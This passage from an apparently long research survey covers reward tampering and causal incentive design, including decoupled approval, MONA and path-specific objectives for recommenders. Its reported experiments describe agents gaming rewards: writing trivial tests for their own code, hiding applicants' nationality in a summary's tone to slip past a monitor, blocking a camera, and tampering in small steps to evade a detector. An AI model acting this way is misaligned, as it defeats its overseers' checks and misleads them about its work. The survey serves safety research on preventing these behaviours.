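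One test uses a version of the grid in which diamonds earn +1 per step and rocks −1, but a switch makes each rock appear to earn +10. A standard learner learned to exploit the switch, while the new method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Results were similar in three other grids and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each.

The method needs initial data that contain no exploitation of the reward. In the grids, Opryshko and colleagues collected these data from a version without the switch, so the agent began with a good estimate of what its designers wanted. In the original grid, the agent begins with a bad estimate. Learning from the user's correction would lower its score by that estimate, so the same check would tend to reject the correction.

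### Learning what the user intends

Another approach, *direct learning*, treats the intended reward as an unknown fact that the agent tries to discover. The agent maximises R(S_t; Θ*), and what the user says or does is evidence about Θ*. The agent cannot tamper with Θ*, because its actions don't affect what the user originally intended. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the approach behind the off-switch game, is an example.

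Suppose such an agent in the grid is initially 80% sure that the user wants rocks. If it gathers the rocks without checking, it expects a reward of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 per step. If it visits the user first, it learns which objects to gather and expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 per step. The visit raises its expected reward by 0.6 per step, so the agent goes to the user as soon as it can and then gathers the diamond.

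Under assumptions like the three above, every path from the user's evidence to the reward passes through the agent's actions. The agent can therefore gain from influencing the evidence only by making it more informative. Designers usually welcome this, but it can lead to harm. If the user does not want to answer, forcing an answer out of them is also worth 0.6 per step, because the reward in this example counts only rocks and diamonds. Everitt and colleagues give forceful interrogation as an example of what their result does not rule out. If the intended reward also covered the user's suffering, the agent would hold back only to the extent that its beliefs about the reward gave weight to that suffering.

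Direct learning also depends heavily on the agent's assumptions about how evidence relates to intentions. Nobody observes Θ* directly, so the agent cannot learn this relation from data, and the designer has to supply it. If an agent wrongly assumes that the user's corrections are random, it remains 80% sure that the user wants rocks after a correction and gathers them anyway. Models that treat the user as roughly rational also do not describe evidence that the agent has corrupted.

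The agent can predict what its reward function would have become under some fixed, safe policy, and maximise that *counterfactual reward function* instead of inferring intentions. In the grid, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds. It then gathers the diamond, whatever its actual settings are. The diagram has two copies of most nodes, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. The agent's real actions do not affect the second copy, so the agent gains only information by changing its actual reward function.

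With this method, the designer does not need to model the user's rationality, provided that the agent can learn how the user corrects the reward function and that the user would behave in the same way under the safe policy. Because the agent aims to gather information, there is the same risk as before that it will press the user for clues about what they would have wanted. It can also ignore a real correction. If the agent breaks a vase and the user then adds a penalty for breakages, the agent may disregard the penalty, because under the safe policy the vase would not have broken and the user would not have added the penalty.

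Both methods let an agent prepare for several possible goals, which may make it more careful about side effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest keeping this benefit with an agent that learns the intended reward but ignores future changes to its learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with a fixed reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist.

### Tampering with what the reward function sees

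A correct reward function can still reward the wrong thing if it receives false information. Everitt and colleagues represent this by adding a node O_t for the observation and a node Θᴼ_t for the relation between the observation and the state. The path A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂ shows that a standard agent can gain by interfering with observation.

In their second grid, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to its right, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a certain tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a picture taped to a camera lens, and it stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area. Language models have a similar incentive in a text version of an older grid, where standing on a bucket makes every tomato plant look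 watered. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini received an average observed reward of 13.26 in this version, against a true score of 3.41.

An agent that uses the same observations as its reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to choose its actions. If the reward function uses a separate camera, the agent doesn't have this reason to keep that camera's observations accurate.

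One remedy is to base the reward on the entire history of actions and observations. In the second grid, the function could give reward only if the agent steps up once, moves right and then stops, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. But designers who knew that policy could simply program it. A history-based reward also cannot prevent tampering with the reward function itself, because a function that has been replaced can no longer penalise the agent.

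Bill Hibbard made a more practical proposal in 2012, which was to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its lens can still track where the real diamond is, and must do so to predict what it will see once the lens is clear. A reward function based on these beliefs gives the agent nothing for the fakes.

The agent may then gain from changing how it represents its beliefs. Suppose it stores 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as the pair (0.9, 0.1). If later training reverses the order, the same confidence becomes (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would read it as 10%. As with changes to the reward function, only an agent that plans for such a change has an incentive to preserve its current representation of the world.

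The second kind of agent no longer gains reward by interfering with its own beliefs, but designers still have to write a reward function that reads those beliefs correctly. In a large neural network, beliefs are patterns of activity that people understand only in part. If the reward function misreads some of these patterns, the agent can exploit the error by producing them. Combining belief-based rewards with current-reward optimisation can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering under the stated assumptions, but it does not help designers decide what to reward.

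### Decoupled approval

These remedies began as theoretical designs. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned a related idea into a learning algorithm. Its agent learns from *approval*, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. Because the rating already accounts for those consequences, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step, which researchers call *myopic* optimisation.

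Myopia alone does not prevent tampering. Suppose a myopic assistant can either work, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next feedback it receives. If the assistant gets feedback on the action it takes, it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

*Decoupled approval* asks for feedback on a different action from the one the agent takes. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

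1. It draws an action a from the agent's policy, and independently draws a query k from the same policy.
2. The agent carries out a, while the supervisor rates k.
3. The agent receives the rating of k, plus any corruption that a has caused.
4. The algorithm makes k more or less likely in future, according to this feedback.

If the assistant currently tampers half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the feedback for every query. Queries about working receive 1 + 5 = 6, and queries about tampering receive 0 + 5 = 5. The feedback for working is 1 higher than the feedback for tampering, however often the assistant tampers.

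The proof for the policy-gradient version follows the same reasoning. With δ for the true approval, c for the corruption and π for the policy, the average update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] E[∇ log π(k | s)].

Because a and k are independent, the corruption that a causes is unrelated to k, so the last term splits into a product. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all queries must add up to 1, so any changes in them add up to 0. On average, the update is therefore the same as it would be with uncorrupted feedback.

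They tested the algorithm in a simulated three-dimensional world described in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). Most simulators send the reward to the agent through a channel it cannot affect. In this one, the distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later readings. The task is to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode.

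Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
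| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row has nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is a fair estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Much of the improvement over the standard agent comes from myopic approval. Agents with ordinary approval did not seek out the blocks, but tampered with them when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed most or all of the remaining tampering above the 6% level. The Q-learning version also needs a correction for querying some actions more often than others. Without that correction, tampering rose from 12% to 19%.

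The penalty failed even though the detector caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent that had not trained against it. An agent trained with the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Decoupled approval, by contrast, worked with a supervisor that did not try to recognise tampering.

The experiment favoured the method because the "supervisor" was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so its approval was accurate and unlimited. Training took about 100 million steps, far more than any person could rate. People may also find it harder to rate an action that the agent proposes but does not carry out, because they never see its consequences.

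The proof assumes that tampering changes the feedback for every query by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. For example, an assistant might persuade its supervisor that persuasion is good. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to the feedback for queries about tampering. If the assistant tampers with probability p, those queries receive 10p on average, while queries about working still receive 1, so working is favored only while p is below 10%. An agent that starts below 10% would learn to stop tampering, and one that starts above 10% would learn to tamper more. This fits their suggestion that the method may tolerate such actions when they are rare.

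### Approval that does not wait for results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) returned to myopic approval with language models in mind. In their method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), the agent maximises only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Unlike in decoupled approval, the agent receives feedback on the action it takes, but the overseer must not base that feedback on how the action turned out.

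In a causal influence diagram of ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can have an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward, so the agent can gain by preparing a trick many steps ahead. In the diagram for MONA, the paths that carry such an incentive end at the current step's reward and approval.

In one experiment, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in and get 2, so blocking the camera increases its total reward unless it takes at least 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, agents needed to plan further ahead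 to do the task, though some intermediate planning horizons still produced the intended behaviour. Under ordinary training, a language model learned to write trivially easy tests for its own code, and MONA prevented this too.

The ban on using results matters, because the multi-step trick returned in another experiment that based approval on them. That experiment set the approval for a step by having a frozen copy of the agent finish the task and scoring the outcome, and the agent in training learned to exploit the copy.

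MONA does not prevent single-step tricks, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems that existed at the time.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, also warns that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval, but says that myopic training should give it far fewer opportunities to do so.

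All these methods change what an agent gains during training, but they do not determine how it will behave when it later has an opportunity that training never offered. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such an agent to a bear cub that a trainer rewards with fish. The cub behaves well while it is small, but as a strong adult it can take the fish from the trainer's hand. Similarly, an AI system that never had a chance to tamper in training might come to understand where its rewards came from and seize control of the source when it can. Uesato and colleagues left this question open in 2020. The answer depends on what the system learned to pursue. A system that learned to do the task can behave identically to one that learned to pursue the reward signal until tampering becomes possible.

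## Objectives that ignore chosen causal paths

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes rewarding the recommender for clicks, except those it gains by changing users' opinions. The designers only have to specify which causal path to exclude. If they instead tried to protect users' opinions by adding a term for opinion to the reward, they would have to decide which opinions are good and how many clicks each is worth, and the recommender would have a reason to push users towards the approved ones.

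### Delicate and stable parts of the world

A part of the environment is *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give several reasons why a reward can be hard to write. There may be no defensible ranking of the outcomes, as with political opinions, or the designers may have a ranking that they cannot describe precisely. They may also be unable to enforce it, as when the agent can alter the program that computes its reward. The law may forbid the agent to pursue an outcome, as with a trading system that could move a market price. An organisation may also want to keep roles separate, as when it expects a judge to apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

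Removing an agent's incentive to influence a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to harm it. A puzzle box, for example, is easy to manipulate but stable. It comes apart if someone presses the right spots, but it survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. Similarly, a website that makes people type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes a project protects the project from accidents but not from an intruder.

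Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are exposed to many different influences. This is less plausible for someone who gets most of their news from a single recommender system.

### Scoring an action with the delicate state held fixed

Let Z be the delicate state, a an action the agent is considering, and ā a *default* action that the designers have chosen. The *path-specific objective* for a is

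E[U_{a, Z_ā}],

the expected utility if the agent did a while Z took the value it would have had under ā. This is a nested potential response, like the one in the definition of an instrumental control incentive. To compute it, the designers first simulate the default action and record Z. They then simulate a with Z forced to the recorded value and add up the utility. If the agent acts several times, they also assume a policy for its later actions and replace Z at every later step.

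Z_ā is the same whichever action the agent takes, so no directed path leads from the decision through Z to the new objective. By the graphical test, the agent then has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

In the running example, let the default be calm posts, which leave the user's opinion neutral. Calm posts then score 0.40 and provocative posts 0.35, so the recommender shows calm posts. The platform gets 0.40 clicks instead of 0.70, but the principal's total of clicks and welfare rises from 0.90 to 1.00.

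Designers can supply the default value in three ways. They can simulate a trusted policy and see how the delicate state develops under it, which Farquhar and colleagues consider the most principled method. They can write a rule for how the state usually changes on its own. Or they can fix the state at its current value, which works if they expect it to change little.

### The barging grid

The first experiment is a small grid in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no reward itself but opens the short path. The person's position is the delicate state, and the redesigned agent scores its plans as if that position stayed at its present value.

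Farquhar and colleagues compare the reward each agent receives with a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging. The agents never see the corrected reward.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward received | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Redesigned | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Redesigned, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long path unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

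While the person is on the path, the redesigned agent calculates that barging would leave the short path blocked, because its score does not count the resulting change in the person's position. If a random action knocks the person into the river, the agent uses the person's new position and takes the short path. It thus adapts to changes in the world without causing them for its own gain. It also has no reason to help the person out of the river.

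Here the designers could simply have penalised barging. The grid shows how the method works when the right answer is obvious, but the method is meant for cases where designers can't write such a penalty.

### Drift in a simulated recommender

The second experiment uses a simulation that Krueger and colleagues built in 2020 to find out whether the hidden incentives from their unit tests also appear in content recommendation. At each step the simulation draws some users, and it draws loyal types more often. The recommender picks a type of article for each user, who clicks with a probability that depends on their interest in it. Good recommendations make users more loyal, and users become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them.

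In the original study, population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best, made predictions more accurate. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and it sped up changes in the user base. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made up the whole audience. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and weaker ones trained this way caused less drift than ordinary recommenders. Context swapping, which moves each recommender to a different copy of the environment after every step, had worked in the unit tests but did not work well here.

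Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation with 10 user types and 10 article types, for 2,000 steps and with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, since a platform may fairly earn loyalty through good service. The recommenders still learned from clicks between rounds of selection, but the score that decided which ones survived now counted the clicks they would have received if users' interests had followed a default course.

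They tried all three kinds of default, using random recommendations as the default policy. All three slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, though the default policy slowed it slightly more. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

Users' interests still drifted under the new score, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. Interests shift faster when users see the same topic more often, and an accurate recommender shows people the topics they already like. The new score removed the reward for changing interests, but accurate recommendations still changed them as a side effect, so users' interests are not stable in this simulation.

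Context swapping slowed drift at first, mainly because the recommenders learned more slowly. Later it made them more accurate, and users' interests drifted further. Swapping also weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because a recommender eventually returns to a copy of the environment that it has already influenced. The copies also become less alike over time, so they become poor stand-ins for what would have happened to the same users.

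The simulation does not show how much real users' interests drift, because its designers wrote the drift into the rules. It also does not measure whether the remaining drift is harmful. Farquhar and colleagues supplied a corrected reward in the grid, but they say they could not do so here because they do not know what users' preferences ought to be.

### Estimates, defaults and side effects

The score of 0.35 for provocative posts cannot be estimated from the platform's logs. Researchers could estimate it only by changing opinions separately from the posts, and with a series of posts, even that is usually not enough to estimate the score.

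Suppose today's post affects whether a user returns tomorrow, and returning affects both tomorrow's clicks and the user's later opinions. The objective should count the effect on clicks and leave out the effect on opinions. Calculating it requires a user whose clicks reflect a return influenced by today's post, but whose opinions develop as if they had seen the default post. No experiment can give one person both histories, and Pearl and two colleagues proved in 2005 that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect when the counted and excluded routes share a variable in this way.

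Designers can compute the objective in a simulation, where they know all the functions. Elsewhere they have to approximate it. Farquhar and colleagues reply that even an inaccurate approximation removes the control incentive, as long as the value substituted for the delicate state does not depend on the agent's action. But errors can change what the agent does. If designers estimated 0.45 instead of 0.35, the recommender would show provocative posts and polarise its users, even though changing their opinions would not raise its score.

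The choice of default matters just as much. In the running example, different defaults give the following scores.

| Default behaviour | Score for calm posts | Score for provocative posts | Recommender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calm | 0.40 | 0.35 | Calm |
| Calm or provocative at random | 0.425 | 0.525 | Provocative |
| Always provocative | 0.45 | 0.70 | Provocative |

If the default policy shows provocative posts more than one time in six, the recommender does too. A random default, like the one in the simulation, would therefore polarise every user in this example. All three versions lack a control incentive on opinion, so checking the graph would not distinguish them. The designers have to choose a default they would be content for users to live with, which requires some of the judgement about opinions that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

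Even with a calm default, a recommender can still cause harm as a side effect. In the variant where provocative posts bring 0.42 clicks from neutral users, the redesigned recommender still polarises its users. A penalty just above 0.02 would stop it, whereas the original recommender needs one above 0.30. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the content a person finds most interesting may also be the content that radicalises them. They note that a single bad outcome can show that a state is unstable, but that stability is hard to prove, because if deliberate influence can harm a state, at least one possible behaviour will harm it. Most of the argument that a recommender is safe therefore depends on evidence about people that the causal analysis does not supply.

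### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues proposed a simpler design in 2021. The platform trains a model of users' original preferences, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks the model predicts instead of the clicks users make. Changing a user's opinion then does not affect the reward. Farquhar and colleagues class this as a path-specific objective with the delicate state held at a fixed value. They also count current-reward optimisation and decoupled approval as special cases.

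The design depends on the data used to train the model. If the platform trains the model on its ordinary logs, the model learns that calm posts bring 0.40 clicks and provocative posts 0.70, because everyone who saw provocative posts had a polarised opinion by the time they clicked. A recommender rewarded for these predictions shows provocative posts, just as before. To avoid this, the model has to predict how people with neutral opinions react to provocative posts, perhaps from clicks they made before their opinions shifted.

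A frozen model also goes out of date. Suppose a sport fan comes to prefer music for reasons unrelated to the platform. The model still predicts 0.6 clicks for sport posts, so the recommender keeps showing them, but the actual figure is now only 0.2. A recommender whose objective used the user's present interest would adapt, like the agent in the barging grid. The platform could retrain the model every month, but a recommender that maximises predicted clicks over a year could then gain by changing users' tastes before the next retraining.

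Rewarding the recommender for keeping preferences constant would give it an incentive to keep users away from good arguments that might change their minds. Krueger and colleagues note that having an incentive to preserve people's preferences is different from having no incentive to change them.

### Optimising one step at a time

Path-specific objectives require designers to know in advance which parts of the world need protection. MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant for agents whose plans people may not understand well enough to list those parts. It cuts every path from an action to later rewards and relies on an overseer's approval to restore the foresight the agent needs. The 2025 paper treats the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks as a special case of MONA in which the environment provides no reward.

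Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise

r_i + γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + …,

where each r is the reward at one step and γ sets the weight of later rewards. MONA maximises only

r_i + r^A_i,

where r^A_i is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In training, the agent carries out the whole task as usual. The algorithm then cuts the record into single steps, adds the approval for each step to its reward, and updates the agent as if each step had been a complete task. Later rewards are therefore not utility nodes in MONA's causal diagram, which is why the agent has no control incentive on later states.

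The effect of this depends on the size of a step. Suppose the recommender shows each user two posts, and each post changes the user's opinion only after they have clicked or moved on. Two provocative posts bring 0.35 + 0.70 = 1.05 clicks, and two calm posts bring 0.80, so ordinary training favours provocative posts. Under MONA without any approval, the recommender chooses a calm first post because it brings 0.40 clicks rather than 0.35. The user's opinion stays neutral, so it chooses a calm post again. In the original example, however, the opinion changes before the click, so a provocative post brings 0.70 clicks within a single step and the recommender chooses it even under MONA. A path-specific objective covers both cases, provided someone has identified opinion as delicate.

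### Writing tests and judging loans

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, using the same rewards for MONA and ordinary training in each. Two of the settings used a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code to pass them. Another language model rates whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the problem. The reward for the code is mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passes. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

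After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting lists, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote varied tests and code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

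An example with invented scores shows why. Suppose the rater gives thorough tests 0.95 and trivial ones 0.90, and the rating has a weight of one tenth, as in the experiment. Code then passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Over both steps, thorough tests earn 0.095 + 0.70 = 0.795 and trivial tests earn 0.090 + 1.00 = 1.090, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, which is 0.095 for thorough tests and 0.090 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough tests.

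If the rater had scored both kinds equally, MONA would have given the model no reason to prefer either. Filan (2025) raised this point in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner replied that a model would probably not begin by writing trivial tests and that nothing in training would push it towards them. He also thought the rater had slightly favoured thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and argued that a human overseer would do the same. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment does not show how well MONA works without such a preference.

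In the second setting, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and this decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

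The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4, although the monitor's penalties were below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to describe Welsh applicants favourably and English applicants with doubt, and to use the tone of its own summary when deciding. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score.

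In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality. The ordinarily trained model still hid nationality in the tone, so the monitor did not cause the concealment. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

In the third setting, the grid with a camera, an agent can block the camera and push two boxes into the hole instead of one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the data that Google DeepMind released for neural-network agents in this grid. By the end of training, ordinary agents exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. For MONA agents, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. The paper's analysis confirms the published result from the original data but does not repeat the experiment.

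MONA could have produced these results merely by keeping agents from discovering the trick. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and it still learned to do the task properly under MONA. The approval in this setting came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, which is more than a real overseer could offer. A fourth setting, in which two bidders might have learned to collude at auctions, was inconclusive because even ordinary training did not produce stable collusion.

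### The cost in performance

MONA can outperform the overseer. If the overseer accurately rates each action by how well an expert would do from that point on, the best MONA policy does at least as well as the expert, and is optimal if the expert is. It can do better than the expert because it can improve on the expert's choice at each step, while imitation could at best match the expert.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the good plans that MONA misses with move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a mistake but which turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned it. In the example with two posts, MONA gets 0.25 fewer clicks per user, which is a loss for the platform even if the users are better off. Accepting such losses is more attractive where the reward is unreliable than in Go, where the reward accurately reflects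 who won.

Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid harmful plans. The agent may take the first step of such a plan because it pays off immediately, and then be in a position to exploit the result. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, so a longer horizon does not always bring more reward. This prevented them from proving that a shorter horizon rules out a given class of tricks. They argue that an agent is much less likely to stumble on such a plan than to find it by optimisation, which is reasonable but unproven.

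### Where the approval comes from

The more the approval depends on what the agent's actions achieve, the more MONA resembles ordinary training. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent, without watching what happens next. The least restrictive overseer lets the task run and approves whatever led to a high reward, which recreates ordinary training.

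If the overseer delegates the prediction, a trick can return unnoticed. For example, if a prediction market set the approval in the loan task, traders might spot the nationality hidden in the tone of a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders rated it highly.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in 2020 that an overseer's imagination can have the same effect. In Filan's version of his example, an AI system writes a book one paragraph at a time. A reader approves the first paragraph because they imagine a book that will sell well, and do not realise that it will be propaganda. The system gains approval for starting a long harmful plan, even though it optimises only one paragraph. Lindner's general case for MONA is that the preparations for a trick usually look odd, so an overseer will discourage them by rating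 them even slightly lower than honest work. This argument is convincing for a blocked camera or ten identical tests, but less so for an attractive first paragraph.

In a first attempt, Heath tried to replace the perfect approval in the camera grid with approval learned from examples. Simple statistical models estimated how likely each action was to lead to intended behaviour or to the trick, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most configurations only once. An agent that seldom completes the task has little opportunity to exploit it, so the absence of tricks may reflect weak training instead of good oversight.

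## Which graph is the right one: modelling choices, repeated decisions and several agents

Every incentive discussed so far depends on the modeller's choice of graph. Several graphs can fit the same data, so a platform could measure its click rates precisely and still draw the wrong arrows.

### Diagrams that fit the same data

In the appendix to their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues compare diagrams that nobody could tell apart by watching the agent. In a simple version of their first pair, the decision D is 0 or 1, and the variable X and the utility U both equal D. The first diagram has the arrows D → X → U. The second has D → X and D → U, but no arrow from X to U. Whatever policy the agent follows, all three values are equal in both diagrams. But if the agent chooses 1 and someone else sets X to 0, utility falls to 0 in the first diagram and stays at 1 in the second, so only the first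 has an instrumental control incentive on X.

The other pair concerns response incentives. Let Y be a fair coin toss and X a copy of it. The agent sees X and earns 1 for matching it. Reversing the arrow, so that X is the toss and Y the copy, leaves every probability unchanged. Y has a response incentive in the original diagram, because changing Y changes X and therefore the decision, but not in the reversed one, where changing Y affects neither X nor the decision.

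Such a mistake could easily happen in a fairness audit. People's religion and where they live can influence each other. Suppose a predictor uses applicants' neighbourhoods. An analyst who draws only the arrow from neighbourhood to religion will conclude that the predictor has no response incentive on religion, and will be wrong if religion also influences neighbourhood.

All four diagrams meet the weaker standard of causality that Heckerman and Shachter used in the 1990s, which concerns only variables downstream of the decision. Incentive analysis therefore requires stronger causal assumptions than decision analysts usually made.

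Miller, Milli and Hardt reached a related conclusion in 2020 about people who adapt to a decision rule, such as applicants who learn how a university scores them. Applicants may respond by improving or by gaming the score. Miller, Milli and Hardt proved that any method for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a causal inference problem in the process. For example, suppose that hours of tutoring and the number of books at home predict grades equally well, but only tutoring improves them, while books just indicate educated parents. Rewarding tutoring would then produce better students, whereas rewarding books would only lead applicants to acquire more books. The university cannot tell from the correlations with grades which one to reward.

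### Missing nodes and missing arrows

If an analyst leaves opinion out of the recommender's graph and draws a single arrow from posts to clicks, the graph still correctly predicts clicks under every policy. However, the only control incentive it can show is the one on clicks. With no node for opinion, it omits the recommender's gain from polarising its users.

A three-node graph that includes opinion but has no arrow from opinion to clicks fails differently, because it falsely implies that changing a user's opinion would never change their clicks. An auditor's report of "no incentive on opinion" is therefore informative only if the graph includes opinion, and true only if the effects left out of the graph really don't exist.

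A missing arrow from X to Y rules out any direct effect, for every user and every setting of the other variables. Leaving out a common cause is also a claim, because the model's background variables must be independent. In the university example, gender is useless to the grade predictor because the diagram contains no route between gender and grades. If men and women tended to choose different subjects, and some subjects had more generous markers, gender would help predict grades.

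A graph that includes every arrow that might exist avoids wrongly omitting one, but it rules out almost nothing. To learn anything from a graph, the analyst has to justify leaving some arrows out.

*Discovering Agents* advises modellers to include only variables that they know how to measure and change. The possible values of each variable should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should exclude a value of another by definition. The running example would break this last rule if "provocative" meant "polarising". The click rate for provocative posts with a neutral opinion would then be meaningless, even though the control incentive on opinion depends on it.

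### Where the arrows come from

A system's design determines its information links and utility nodes, but finding the other arrows requires experiments. A platform that assigns posts at random can learn how posts affect both opinions and clicks. To learn whether opinions affect clicks, it has to change opinions in some other way, and polarising people on purpose would cause the harm the experiment was meant to study. The platform could instead compare clicks before and after a televised debate that hardened its users' opinions. This works only if the debate affected clicks through opinions alone and not, for instance, by making people spend more time online, so the platform replaces an assumption about the arrow from opinions to clicks with the assumption that the debate has no other path to clicks.

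The analyst has to make assumptions about whatever design and experiments leave open. Everitt and colleagues add that relationships that change over time are hard to express in causal diagrams. For example, the effect of opinion on clicks may be negligible in an ordinary month and strong during an election campaign.

### Two proposals from 2026

Analysts usually decide which variables feed into a utility node by asking what someone cares about. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) argues that causal knowledge should constrain the answer. How much we value a headache pill depends on whether we have a headache, because we think the pill relieves headaches. If we learned that the pill had no effect, its value to us should stop depending on the headache.

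Vassend defines the value of x given y as what x adds once y is already in place:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

The *causal Markov condition for value* says that once we know a variable's direct effects, its value should not depend on anything else, except possibly its own causes. Suppose an antibiotic directly affects only the patient's symptoms and whether they have an adverse reaction. A risk factor for adverse reactions matters when we decide whether to prescribe the drug, but once we know both outcomes, it should make no further difference to the drug's value.

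The condition applies only if the graph includes every shared effect of its variables. For example, someone might value orange juice and a medicine independently, then discover that together they cause a nasty side effect, which needs its own node. Similarly, a platform might judge provocative posts and late-night notifications separately and miss that together they keep people awake.

Vassend uses the condition in an algorithm that builds influence diagrams. For incentive analysis, the condition seems more useful for diagramming what the principal wants than what the agent optimises. It describes how a reasonable person's values should fit the causal facts, but a recommender's designers may program a reward that is not reasonable.

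Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, study how to build large models from smaller ones. Their *structural causal decision model* extends the structural causal influence model in two ways. Earlier variables can limit which actions are available, and some inputs can be left without a probability distribution so that another model can supply them.

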